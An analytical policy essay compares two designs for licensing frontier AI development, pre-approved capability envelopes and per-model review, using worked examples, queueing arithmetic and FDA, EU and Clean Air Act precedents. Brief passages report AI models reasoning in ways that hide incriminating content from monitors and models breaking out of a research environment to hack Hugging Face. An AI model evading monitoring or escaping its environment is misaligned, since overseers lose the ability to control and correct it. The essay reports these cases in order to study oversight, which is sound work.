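# AI development licenses with pre-approved capability limits, compared with case-by-case review

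## Two ways to license AI development

An AI development license is a permission a company must hold before it can train or modify certain AI models. Governments already license airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and some US senators have proposed extending licensing to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached.

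Under case-by-case review, a regulator must approve each new model or major change before the work goes ahead. Under an envelope license, the regulator approves in advance all development that stays inside a capability envelope, a set of limits on what the developer's models can do. If a model exceeds a limit, the developer must halt. Case-by-case review lets the regulator examine every new model and major change, but the developer has to wait each time. An envelope license removes most of the waiting, provided that the limits are set correctly and can be measured reliably.

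### How a frontier model is made

Smith (2024) explains in *Licensing Frontier AI Development* that training begins with a system of random values on a cluster that typically holds thousands of specialized chips. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the system practices predicting the next word or part of a word in enormous amounts of text. Developers track its progress by its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills improve less smoothly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed to arithmetic and unscrambling words as abilities that had appeared quite suddenly in larger models, though they noted that other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are.

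Post-training follows and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Post-training can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Developers also save versions during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes "snapshots" from various points in training and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. One pretraining run can therefore produce many models with different abilities. More versions keep appearing after release, because further training on special data or access to better tools can add abilities to a model that its developer considered finished.

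Internal deployment, the stage between training and release, is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for AI research. Outsiders know little about this stage. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies have become more open about their external releases, but the rules they follow for internal deployment remain far less clear.

Claude Mythos Preview shows how much can happen before a model is released. Early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable, and Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a new model widely, to check that it would not damage the company's own systems. Staff had an early version from February 24, 2026. The public document, published six weeks later on April 7, reported a "striking leap" in cyber capabilities over earlier models, including the ability to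 find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. On June 9, fifteen weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic released a later model, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with added safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

A regulator with power only over general release would have had no say during those fifteen weeks, and would never have had one over Mythos Preview itself. Anderljung and colleagues had already noted in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment, and that thieves can steal a model before its release. Both are reasons for a license to cover development too, which is where the choice between the two designs begins to matter.

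### Approval for each model, or approval up to a limit

The paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches how case-by-case review might develop in steps. Companies would first notify the government of planned training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps as a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Eventually, regulators might have to approve particular runs in advance, as they do for rocket launches and some biological experiments. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, calls rules of this kind "approval regulation".

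The United States has already seen an informal version of case-by-case review at the release stage. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, OpenAI held its model GPT-5.6 to a limited preview on June 26, 2026 at the government's request. News of official approval for a broad launch came twelve days later, on July 8. OpenAI had already finished building the model when the wait began.

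An envelope license has more parts. It must state what the developer may do without asking: train new models, modify old ones, and use them for its own research. It also needs a measurable limit, such as a score on a set of tests. The regulator would normally set that limit some way below the capability level it considers dangerous, and the distance between the two is the safety margin. The developer must test its models, because a model can exceed a licensed limit, an event called a crossing, without anyone having measured it. After a crossing, the developer is under a mandatory halt, a duty to stop specified activities until it has permission to resume. The license also needs a procedure for the regulator to grant a higher limit, because otherwise work could not resume after the first halt.

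An invented example makes this easier to follow. Suppose that a developer named Tarn holds a license with these terms:

1. Tarn may train, modify and use internally any model that stays within two limits. Public release needs separate permission.
2. The model may solve at most 40 of 100 secret AI research tasks, each about a week's work for an expert, and may break into at most 3 of 20 well-defended test networks.
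3. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access, tests every saved version before staff use it, and tests any model in training every 14 days.
4. If a score exceeds either limit, Tarn stops training that model, withdraws it from internal use within 24 hours and informs the regulator. Tarn may keep using older versions. It resumes when the regulator grants a higher limit or accepts new safeguards.

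The regulator believes real danger starts at around 60 research tasks, so the safety margin on the first limit is 20 tasks. Tarn produces three versions of one model, each after 21 days of additional post-training. The regulator takes 30 days to review each version, a figure chosen only for the arithmetic, and testing time is short enough to ignore. Under case-by-case review, Tarn may not start on the next version until the regulator has approved the previous one.

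| Version | Research tasks | Networks | Envelope license | Case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 0 | Ready on day 0, work continues | Ready on day 0, approval on day 30 |
| 2 | 34 | 1 | Ready on day 21, work continues | Ready on day 51, approval on day 81 |
| 3 | 47 | 1 | Ready on day 42, halt, decision on day 72 | Ready on day 102, decision on day 132 |

The regulator has to answer the same question about version 3 under either design. Under the envelope license, it answers 60 days sooner, only because it skips two reviews of models it would have approved anyway. It also conducts one review instead of three, which helps an agency short of experts.

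The drawback of the 60 days is that nobody in government looked at version 2. Its scores were fine, but a model can change for the worse in ways that capability limits don't measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra gives a real example. The model respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor did, but it was also more able to control its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which weakens one of the main methods for monitoring it. A reviewer might have stopped to examine a finding like that about version 2, but no clause in Tarn's license requires anyone to do so.

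A second weakness is that a model can cross a limit between tests. Suppose the 14-day test of version 3, on day 35, gave a score of 38. The model then crossed the limit during the following week, and Tarn kept training it without knowing. The test before internal use caught the problem before staff used the model, but a thief could already have taken it. If the last week of training had raised the score to 65, the model would have exceeded the safety margin as well. Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that frontier developers should avoid large jumps in capability between generations. An envelope license depends heavily on developers following that advice, because limits and test intervals work best when capability increases in small steps.

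Case-by-case review can also fail if the law defines "major change" too narrowly. All three versions of Tarn come from one pretraining run. If the law counted only a new pretraining run as a new model, the regulator would never review versions 2 and 3, and the supposedly stricter regime would miss a capability gain that the envelope license caught.

The two designs overlap, because an envelope license removes review only for versions that stay inside the envelope. If each version gains about *g* points on the test and the regulator sets each new limit *L* points above the last, a review comes roughly once every *L*/*g* versions. Where *L* is no larger than *g*, nearly every version crosses the limit, and the envelope license works like case-by-case review. The essay Keep the Future Human describes a similar scheme for computing power, in which chips could be licensed for a fixed amount of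 training before the user needs new permission. If the amounts are small enough, re-licensing becomes nearly continuous.

A government choosing between the two designs is choosing how often review happens and what triggers it. Case-by-case review happens whenever the developer has a new version, while review under an envelope license depends on measured capability. The envelope license works less well if models start to gain more points per version, because reviews then bunch together unless the regulator widens its steps, and wider steps allow larger increases in capability between reviews. Its reviews will also tend to be harder, since the easy cases pass without one, so thirty days may be enough for version 1 and far too few for version 3.

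### Where the parts come from

The licensing half of the design dates from 2023. That May, a US Senate subcommittee heard testimony on rules for AI, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley later proposed a framework that included licenses for advanced models. Anderljung and colleagues developed the idea further. They distinguished a license to deploy a model widely from a license to develop one, and suggested that a development license might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. They thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, and doubted that the models of the day needed it. They noted in a footnote that a government could license either the activity or the company. An envelope license is closer to licensing the company, since it covers a whole program of work.

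In January 2024, Smith, a policy analyst at the research organization RAND, added the option of a single license, granted before development starts, that the developer keeps by meeting conditions throughout training and deployment. Smith also added testing at regular intervals during training, and thought that speed might be the most important quality in a regulator. Advance approval reduces the need for speed, because a slow agency does less harm to a developer that rarely has to wait for it.

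ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief by a campaign group, includes a limited form of advance approval. It proposes a training license for any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Applicants would have to present plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting down systems that pose unacceptable risks. A separate license for applications would be granted automatically to submissions that are "substantially similar" to existing licenses and have no significant capability upgrades. This resembles a pre-approved capability limit, but it applies to products built on a licensed model. For the models themselves, ControlAI wants flat prohibitions with no route to a higher limit, including a ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems.

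The idea of tying a capability level to a required action comes from AI companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The first framework dates from September 2023. Nine defined capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), came close to a pre-approved capability limit. If testing showed that a model was sufficiently below the thresholds, the company continued under its existing safety standard. Anthropic's chief executive and another company officer made that judgment. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy for companies to adapt, takes the same approach. Companies test models during development to confirm that they remain below deliberately cautious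 thresholds, and adopt stricter measures once they do not.

Companies have revised these frameworks repeatedly, and none gives a public authority the decision solely because a model crosses a threshold. Crossing one usually leads to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches its High threshold, and during development for one that reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. The company tightened its protections and released the model two days later. OpenAI had paused some frontier training, including work on Astra, but it did so after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). An envelope license would instead have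 relied on the capability measurement to stop the work.

It has at least become feasible for outsiders to measure unreleased models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored those models. This was a pilot. An envelope license would make such access a condition of operating at all.

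The recent proposals closest to a capability limit came out of the debate over "pacing" AI development, which began in July 2026 with an open letter by more than a thousand employees of AI companies. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a cap on the capability of models that companies may use to automate AI research. The cap might rise over time, and auditors would see evaluations of internal models. The group prefers a simpler version based on a model's age, and neither version involves a license. In August, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggested an if-then rule for pacing, with thresholds for automated AI research and a response once a company exceeds one. The response would be gentler than a halt, giving companies incentives to move staff and computing power out of the riskiest research and into safety work or wider use of the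 models they already have.

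## Review times and the speed of model development

Critics of case-by-case review say a developer would finish its next model long before a regulator finished reviewing the last one. Whether they are right depends on how much time passes between new versions and how long a review takes. Evidence on both improved in 2026, though much of it comes from companies describing their own work.

### How often new versions appear

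Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, announced Gemini 4 Neon on November 18 in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It was Google's fourth model release in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). The releases were therefore 12 to 16 days apart on average, depending on whether the seven weeks begin with the first of the four.

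The number of releases is only a lower bound on the number of versions a development license would cover, because the license would also apply to some saved versions that never leave the company. Release counts can also overstate how often models change in important ways. On Artificial Analysis's general index, Neon scored 61, one point above Google's previous model, Gemini 4 Carbon. The larger differences were in price and speed, with Neon taking about 21 minutes per task and Carbon about 36. Under case-by-case review, Neon might have needed a full review despite scoring only one point higher.

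AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, which could further shorten the interval between models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish the share of their AI research that AI performs. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D work, up from less than 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

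The amount of code developers write is a poor guide to the speed of model development. Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before they used coding agents, The Decoder reported, but the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Claude Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

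Better evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, and that the estimate was only 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than most real work. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause and found no bottleneck holding progress back.

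Google has given different accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI development. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind said it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. A month later, Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) also linked it to the faster launch schedule. The lab may have changed its mind, or AI may be helping it to release models more often without increasing each month's progress. I give more weight to the index than to an interview, but neither shows how many versions exist inside the company.

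Fourteen days is a reasonable assumption for *D* at a fast developer and fits Google's releases. Internal versions may appear more often, and large advances appear less often.

### How long reviews take

The shortest reviews take days. Anthropic spent 24 hours on its internal check of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent twelve days in limited preview before news of government approval. Neither figure measures how long a thorough examination would take. Commercial pressure can also shorten testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, after allowing months for GPT-4.

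METR's published reviews give a better idea of how much time a careful outside reviewer needs. On May 8, 2026, 92 days after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the model posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5 and covered the models Anthropic had on July 15, 113 days earlier. Anthropic's report on those models was public by August 14, when Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) described it, so METR's review came about twelve weeks after that.

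These are delays before publication, and the reviewers did not work on the question every day. The effort behind the November documents is clearer. METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and, according to Bot Mutiny, took the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees. That is roughly 28 person-weeks for one company and one area of risk. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

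The May review also shows that a reviewer who decides early has less evidence. METR found Anthropic's argument inadequate because it relied on a small staff survey and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion. It accepted it because more evidence had arrived since the release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A regulator deciding before release could not have known whether such reports would appear, and would have had to refuse, ask for more evidence or approve the model on an argument it found weak.

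Other US regulators are slower, and their official deadlines understate the wait. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days to decide on a high-risk medical device. The clock stops or restarts when the agency needs more information from the company, and the FDA's current agreement with industry sets a goal of about 285 days for the average total time. For devices similar to ones already on sale, the FDA's target is 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the company, but the total has been closer to five months in recent years.

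Aircraft approval has no comparable deadline. Under Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rules, an application to certify a large airliner expires after five years unless the agency extends it. Boeing applied for approval of the 737 MAX, a modified version of an older design, in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate usually takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. The aircraft and drug figures include years of engineering or clinical trials by the companies, so they are not review times in the sense of *R*. They show how long a product can take to reach the market when a regulator requires evidence from the physical world.

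Ninety days is a fair starting assumption for a thorough outside review of a frontier model. That is close to METR's record, and a full review would have to cover more than automated research.

### What the numbers imply

Suppose that a developer produces a new version every 14 days (*D*) and each review takes 90 days (*R*). If reviews can overlap, about *R*/*D*, or 6.4, are in progress at any moment, so the regulator needs at least seven teams for this one developer. If each version must wait until the regulator has approved the last, at most 365/*R*, or about four, can go ahead in a year.

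Even four versions a year is optimistic, because it assumes that the next version is ready on the day the regulator approves the previous one. If the developer is not allowed to start work on the next version until that day, as in the Tarn example, each cycle takes *R* + *D* days, which allows 3.5 versions a year. Without review, the developer would produce 26.

| Review time *R* | Teams needed, *D* = 7 | Teams needed, *D* = 14 | Teams needed, *D* = 30 | Most versions a year, 365/*R* | Versions a year if work waits, *D* = 14 |
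|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 | 1 | 1 | 52 | 17 |
| 14 days | 2 | 1 | 1 | 26 | 13 |
| 30 days | 5 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 8 |
| 90 days | 13 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 180 days | 26 | 13 | 6 | 2 | 1.9 |

Which formula applies depends on what the developer needs permission to do. If it needs approval only to release a model, it can keep building during the review. Each model reaches the public 90 days late, but the number released per year stays the same if the regulator has enough review teams. If the developer needs approval to continue development, reviews cannot overlap, because later versions build on earlier ones. Hiring more teams then helps only if it shortens each review.

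The claim that case-by-case review cannot keep pace is too strong for releases but about right for development, even when development is much slower than Google's. If a developer produces one new version a month, a 90-day review still reduces twelve versions a year to three.

Under an envelope license, a developer still waits *R* days for a review when a version crosses the limit. If one version in *N* does so and all work stops during the review, the developer completes 365*N*/(*ND* + *R*) versions a year. With *N* = 6, and *D* and *R* still 14 and 90 days, that is about 12.6 versions, more than three times the figure under case-by-case review but less than half of 26. A developer allowed to continue with older models during the review would lose less.

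### Long queues

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, made the best-known objection to a licensing agency when he warned that it would "create long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). The DMV in Kahn's title is the Department of Motor Vehicles, the state office where Americans get driving licenses, often after a long wait. Sacks added that the queues would handicap the United States against China, which would not accept the same limits.

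Sacks is right that queues form easily. Seven teams are just enough for the developer in the example, and they would be busy 92 percent of the time. In the standard queueing model, where arrivals and review times vary randomly around their averages, a new version would wait an average of 121 days for a free team before its 90-day review began. The average wait falls to 27 days with eight teams and 9 days with nine. Real versions probably arrive more regularly than in this model, which would shorten the waits, but a regulator funded for the average workload would still fall badly behind.

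Two extra teams would remove most of the queue, and they need not be large. Nine teams the size of METR's at Anthropic would employ about 23 people. Amodei wants mandatory testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. If each took as much work as METR's assessment, the total would be about 90 people per developer. Amodei would also let private organizations do the testing under government inspection, which would make more reviewers available. Finding that many qualified people may be hard. Hiring them would shorten the queue, but each review would still take 90 days.

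Kahn replies to Sacks that plenty of regulated industries thrive. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, and most people support licensing drivers and inspecting cars. These examples counter the charge that regulation kills competition, but they are little help in judging its effect on speed, since restaurants don't make major changes every two weeks. Sacks's comparison to the DMV is also odd, because the DMV licenses a driver for several years and does not approve each trip, which is closer to an envelope license than to the regime he fears.

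Kahn points out that some Chinese rules, such as those on labeling AI-generated content, are already stricter than American ones. But labeling rules do not delay training, so a review that delays only American developers would still set them back relative to foreign ones.

### Delay as the purpose

Another answer to Sacks is that slower development would be good. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that safety work needs time to catch up with capability. In 2023 he rejected slowing down because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wants companies to take enough time to safeguard their models and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want training to halt.

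A developer can use such time to improve its safeguards, as OpenAI has shown. After its models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused parts of its training for two weeks, Kahn reports. It kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it introduced stricter test environments and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning.

If delay is the aim, case-by-case review has the advantage that it can cancel nearly all of the effect of faster development on output. Suppose that AI assistance doubles the speed of development and *D* falls from 14 days to 7. Without review, output doubles from 26 versions a year to 52. With a 90-day review and no development during the review, it rises only from 3.5 to 3.8.

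However, a developer that gets only four approvals a year will try to fit more into each version, perhaps by training for longer or submitting several improvements together. Capability growth would then slow by much less than the number of versions suggests, and it would come in larger jumps, which are harder to test safely. The policy would also delay a model like Neon, one point better than the last, as much as one with a sudden gain in hacking ability. A government that wants to slow development can do so more directly, for instance by requiring a waiting period before developers use a stronger model to help build the next one.

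### Making reviews shorter

Case-by-case review becomes much more practical if the review time, *R*, falls to days. If each review took 12 days, one review team could keep up with a new version every 14 days, and a developer that had to wait for each approval could complete 14 versions a year. If each review took one day, the developer could complete 24, nearly as many as with no review.

Standing reviewers could save a good deal of time. METR spent much of its eleven weeks learning how Anthropic works and what its data meant. Embedded evaluators would not have to repeat that for every version and could concentrate on what had changed. AI can also speed up reviews. METR used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. Using a tool supplied by the company under review raises a question of independence, but a regulator could pay for its own.

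Automated testing is the other hope, but the trend there is less encouraging. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's latest survey of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that the tasks AI can complete reliably are getting longer, doubling in length about every four months according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Before a model can be tested on work that takes an expert several weeks, someone has to write such tasks and find out how long people need for them.

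Some evidence also needs judgment more than testing. METR wrote that much of what it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained unsure how to combine it. More computing power would not have resolved that uncertainty.

Very short reviews would also make case-by-case review almost the same as a license with pre-approved capability limits. A regulator that has one day per model can do little more than run a fixed set of tests and approve any model that scores below a certain level. The main difference would be that the regulator runs the tests and signs off each result.

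Envelope licenses face the same measurement difficulty. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July 15 models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. It published that view in November and was still not certain. If that threshold had been the limit in an envelope license, Anthropic could have kept working for sixteen weeks after crossing it. An envelope license halts work only once a test detects that a limit has been crossed, so its limits have to be ones that an evaluator can check within days.

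## How other regulators approve changes in advance

Some regulators already approve changes before companies make them. The FDA approves a list of specific changes to medical software. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and state agencies let factories decide what to change as long as their total pollution stays under a cap. The cap is the closer model for a capability envelope because it limits a result rather than listing permitted changes.

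### Planned updates to medical software

The maker of an AI tool that reads medical scans can often improve it by retraining it on new data. Ordinarily, a significant update needs a new submission to the FDA and months of waiting. In 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The company can then make the updates in the plan without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives advice on writing a plan for AI software.

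*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* explains that a plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the changes the company wants to make. The modification protocol covers how the company will develop and test each change, and what results the change must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Suitable changes for surgical software include algorithm refinements and improvements to performance or safety.

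After approval, the company must make the updates exactly as the plan describes, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025). It needs a new submission for any change outside the plan, and for any listed change that cannot be made using the agreed methods or that fails its tests.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease without surgery, has had such an update. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the conditions. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). No patient's data could appear in both the training set and the final test. Before deployment, the developers also had to show that the new version was no worse than the old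 one for particular groups of patients.

Most AI medical devices still have no plan for changes approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 devices authorized in 2024, of which 28 (16.7 percent) had a plan, including 15 in radiology. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans only that year, so the share may have grown since. The total number of AI devices rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Each update under a plan could save months, but a count of plans does not show how many updates companies have made or how much time they have saved.

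### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices and tools for selecting job applicants. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In many cases the provider may do this check itself.

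Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and recorded it in the technical documentation. According to the Act's preamble (European Commission, *Recital 128*), a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose can turn a product into a new system that needs its own assessment, but automatic adaptation within planned bounds does not.

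The exception is less clear in practice. Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU* says the scope of the duty remains uncertain for medical devices that keep learning, which must also satisfy the EU's device rules.

Article 43(4) also gives frontier developers little direct help. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do not require a conformity assessment. The exception is for systems that adapt while in use, whereas frontier developers tend to train a new version and then replace the old one. The article is a precedent for exempting planned changes from review, but it does not exempt every change that stays below a measured limit.

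### Pollution caps for whole factories

Under the Clean Air Act, a company generally needs permission before it builds or modifies equipment that pollutes the air. The strictest federal review applies to "major" sources, usually those that emit more than 100 tons of a pollutant a year, and to major changes at such sites. A plantwide applicability limit instead caps a site's total emissions of a pollutant. The company can add, move or replace equipment without triggering the major review as long as the site's emissions stay under the cap.

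In the 1990s, EPA and several states tried "flexible permits" that combined such caps with advance approval for categories of change. EPA's *Evaluation of Implementation Experiences with Innovative Air Permits* (2002) examined six of them, held by 3M, DaimlerChrysler, Imation, Intel, Lasco Bathware and Saturn. Five of the sites reduced their total emissions while the permit was in effect, and the sixth reduced its emissions per unit of production. All six state and local agencies told EPA they could detect violations and enforce the permits.

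Intel's chip factory in Aloha, Oregon, made the most use of this freedom. New generations of chips appeared every 12 to 24 months, and Intel refitted production lines there three times during the permit, which ran from October 1995 to October 1999. Between refits, engineers kept adjusting tools and chemicals. Oregon's ordinary rules required state approval for a change that increased a source's capacity to emit. Officials had up to 60 days to respond, and the company could go ahead if they did not.

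EPA (2002) estimated with Intel and the state that Intel's factory made 150 to 200 changes a year that would probably have needed approval or a ruling that none was necessary. With the flexible permit, Intel needed no individual construction approvals. Intel estimated that it avoided about $1,200 in paperwork per change, but it cared more about avoiding delays, which it said could cost several million dollars in a few days.

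Intel saved less than 60 days on some of those changes. Oregon rarely demanded approval for a change that added less than a ton a year, and officials thought Intel could have grouped some changes into one application. Intel said that for up to a third of the changes, it could have ordered equipment and made other preparations during the wait. The clearest savings were in experiments where each step depended on the result of the last. Five such steps could have meant up to 300 days of waiting. AI developers face the same problem when they need approval for each version before starting on the next.

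The other companies made around 20 changes a year or fewer, but they told EPA that making a few critical changes quickly could matter more than the total number of changes. Flexible permits cost more to write than ordinary ones, and agencies typically recovered the extra cost within three years. Intel's permit took almost two years to write, partly because it was the first of its type in Oregon.

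These results probably make flexible permits look better than they were. EPA had helped create the pilots it was evaluating, it chose sites partly for their willingness to take part, and many of the estimates came from the companies. Intel's emissions of volatile organic compounds, the solvent vapors that help form smog, fell by about a third, from 82.5 tons in 1995 to 55.6 in 1999. EPA's summary reports a larger cut, from 190 tons a year to 56, because it starts from the cap instead of Intel's emissions. Intel had made larger cuts per unit of production before the permit, from roughly 90 tons per billion units in 1991 to under 20 in 1995, while Oregon was informally ignoring small changes.

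Intel estimated its emissions by measuring how much solvent entered the factory, subtracting what it recovered or shipped out as waste, and assuming the rest had evaporated. Every two months it divided that remainder by the area of silicon it had processed, then multiplied the result by each week's production to check a second limit, of 8 tons a week. Intel's later tests suggested that this method overstated emissions by 10 to 15 percent, because some solvent left the factory in wastewater.

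EPA's reviewers noticed that Intel had a weekly limit but that its waste figures arrived only every two months. They decided this mattered little because production was steady and Intel stayed far below the cap. Its annual emissions never reached half of the cap, even after Intel voluntarily lowered the cap to 160 tons in 1996. The wide margin made up for slow measurement, and a safety margin in an envelope license has to do the same. Because of that margin, the Intel permit doesn't show what happens when a company reaches its limit.

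### The dispute over caps in Texas

How much room a cap leaves depends on how the regulator sets the baseline. For the federal limits in the pilots, agencies typically took a site's average actual emissions over the previous two years and added 39 tons, one ton less than the increase that would trigger a major review. Oregon started from actual emissions in 1977 or 1978. Texas started from potential emissions, adding up what each piece of equipment would emit at expected maximum capacity with the best available control technology, meaning the best pollution controls that were practical and affordable. Until Texas revised the method, the total could include an extra allowance of up to 9 percent.

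A hypothetical factory emits 100 tons a year. It emitted 150 tons in 1978 and would emit 170 tons a year at full capacity with good controls.

| Method | Calculation | Cap | Room above current emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pilots | 100 + 39 | 139 tons | 39 tons |
| Oregon, with no later adjustments | 1978 emissions | 150 tons | 50 tons |
| Texas, without the extra allowance | Full capacity with good controls | 170 tons | 70 tons |
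| Texas, with the full 9 percent | 170 × 1.09 | 185 tons | 85 tons |

The Texas method can also be stricter than the federal one. If the same factory had poor controls and emitted 300 tons a year, the federal method would allow 339 tons, while Texas would still set the cap at 170 or 185. The federal cap is higher because it is based on actual emissions, so a company that polluted more in the past may emit more in the future. A cap based on potential emissions avoids this problem but can let a company emit more than it ever has.

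Texas submitted its flexible permit program for federal approval in November 1994. EPA was supposed to decide within 18 months but took until July 2010, when it rejected the program. By then about 140 sites held flexible permits. In *Approval and Promulgation of Implementation Plans; Texas* (2010), EPA objected that the rules might let major sources avoid the stricter review, that the state had no repeatable method for setting caps, and that state officials had too much discretion over monitoring. It also objected that holders of major-source permits could use caps based on allowed emissions, which it said the Clean Air Act prohibited for them.

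Critics also worried about emissions from individual units under a site-wide cap. In Plushnick-Masti (2010), *EPA: Texas permit violates Clean Air Act*, an Associated Press report, the lawyer Kelly Haragan warned that one unit near a refinery's fence could emit far more toxic gas than the law allowed while the whole site stayed under its cap. In some refinery towns, homes and schools were only yards from the fence.

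Texas permit files gave the critics some support. Environmental groups opposing a proposal by the state's environmental agency, TCEQ, quoted several in the Environmental Integrity Project's *Opposition to TCEQ's Proposed Two-Step Process for Flex Permits* (2010). In one case, BP planned a change at its Texas City refinery that would slightly increase actual emissions. The reviewer decided a study of health effects was unnecessary because allowed emissions would stay the same. In another, three heaters at the refinery fell short of the control standard used to calculate the cap, but BP had compensated by controlling other units more tightly. The groups said they did not know whether any of their examples broke the law.

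EPA lost in court by a 2–1 vote. Judge Jolly (2012), writing for the majority in *State of Texas v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, found that EPA had offered neither evidence nor a convincing theory of how the program would interfere with the Clean Air Act. He wrote that the Texas rules already required major sources to go through the stricter review, and that the Act did not require a "replicable" method for setting caps. Jolly thought the method met that test anyway, because an outsider could reproduce a cap from the permit application. The dissenting judge, Patrick Higginbotham, replied that the rules were ambiguous about major sources and that EPA could reject them for that reason.

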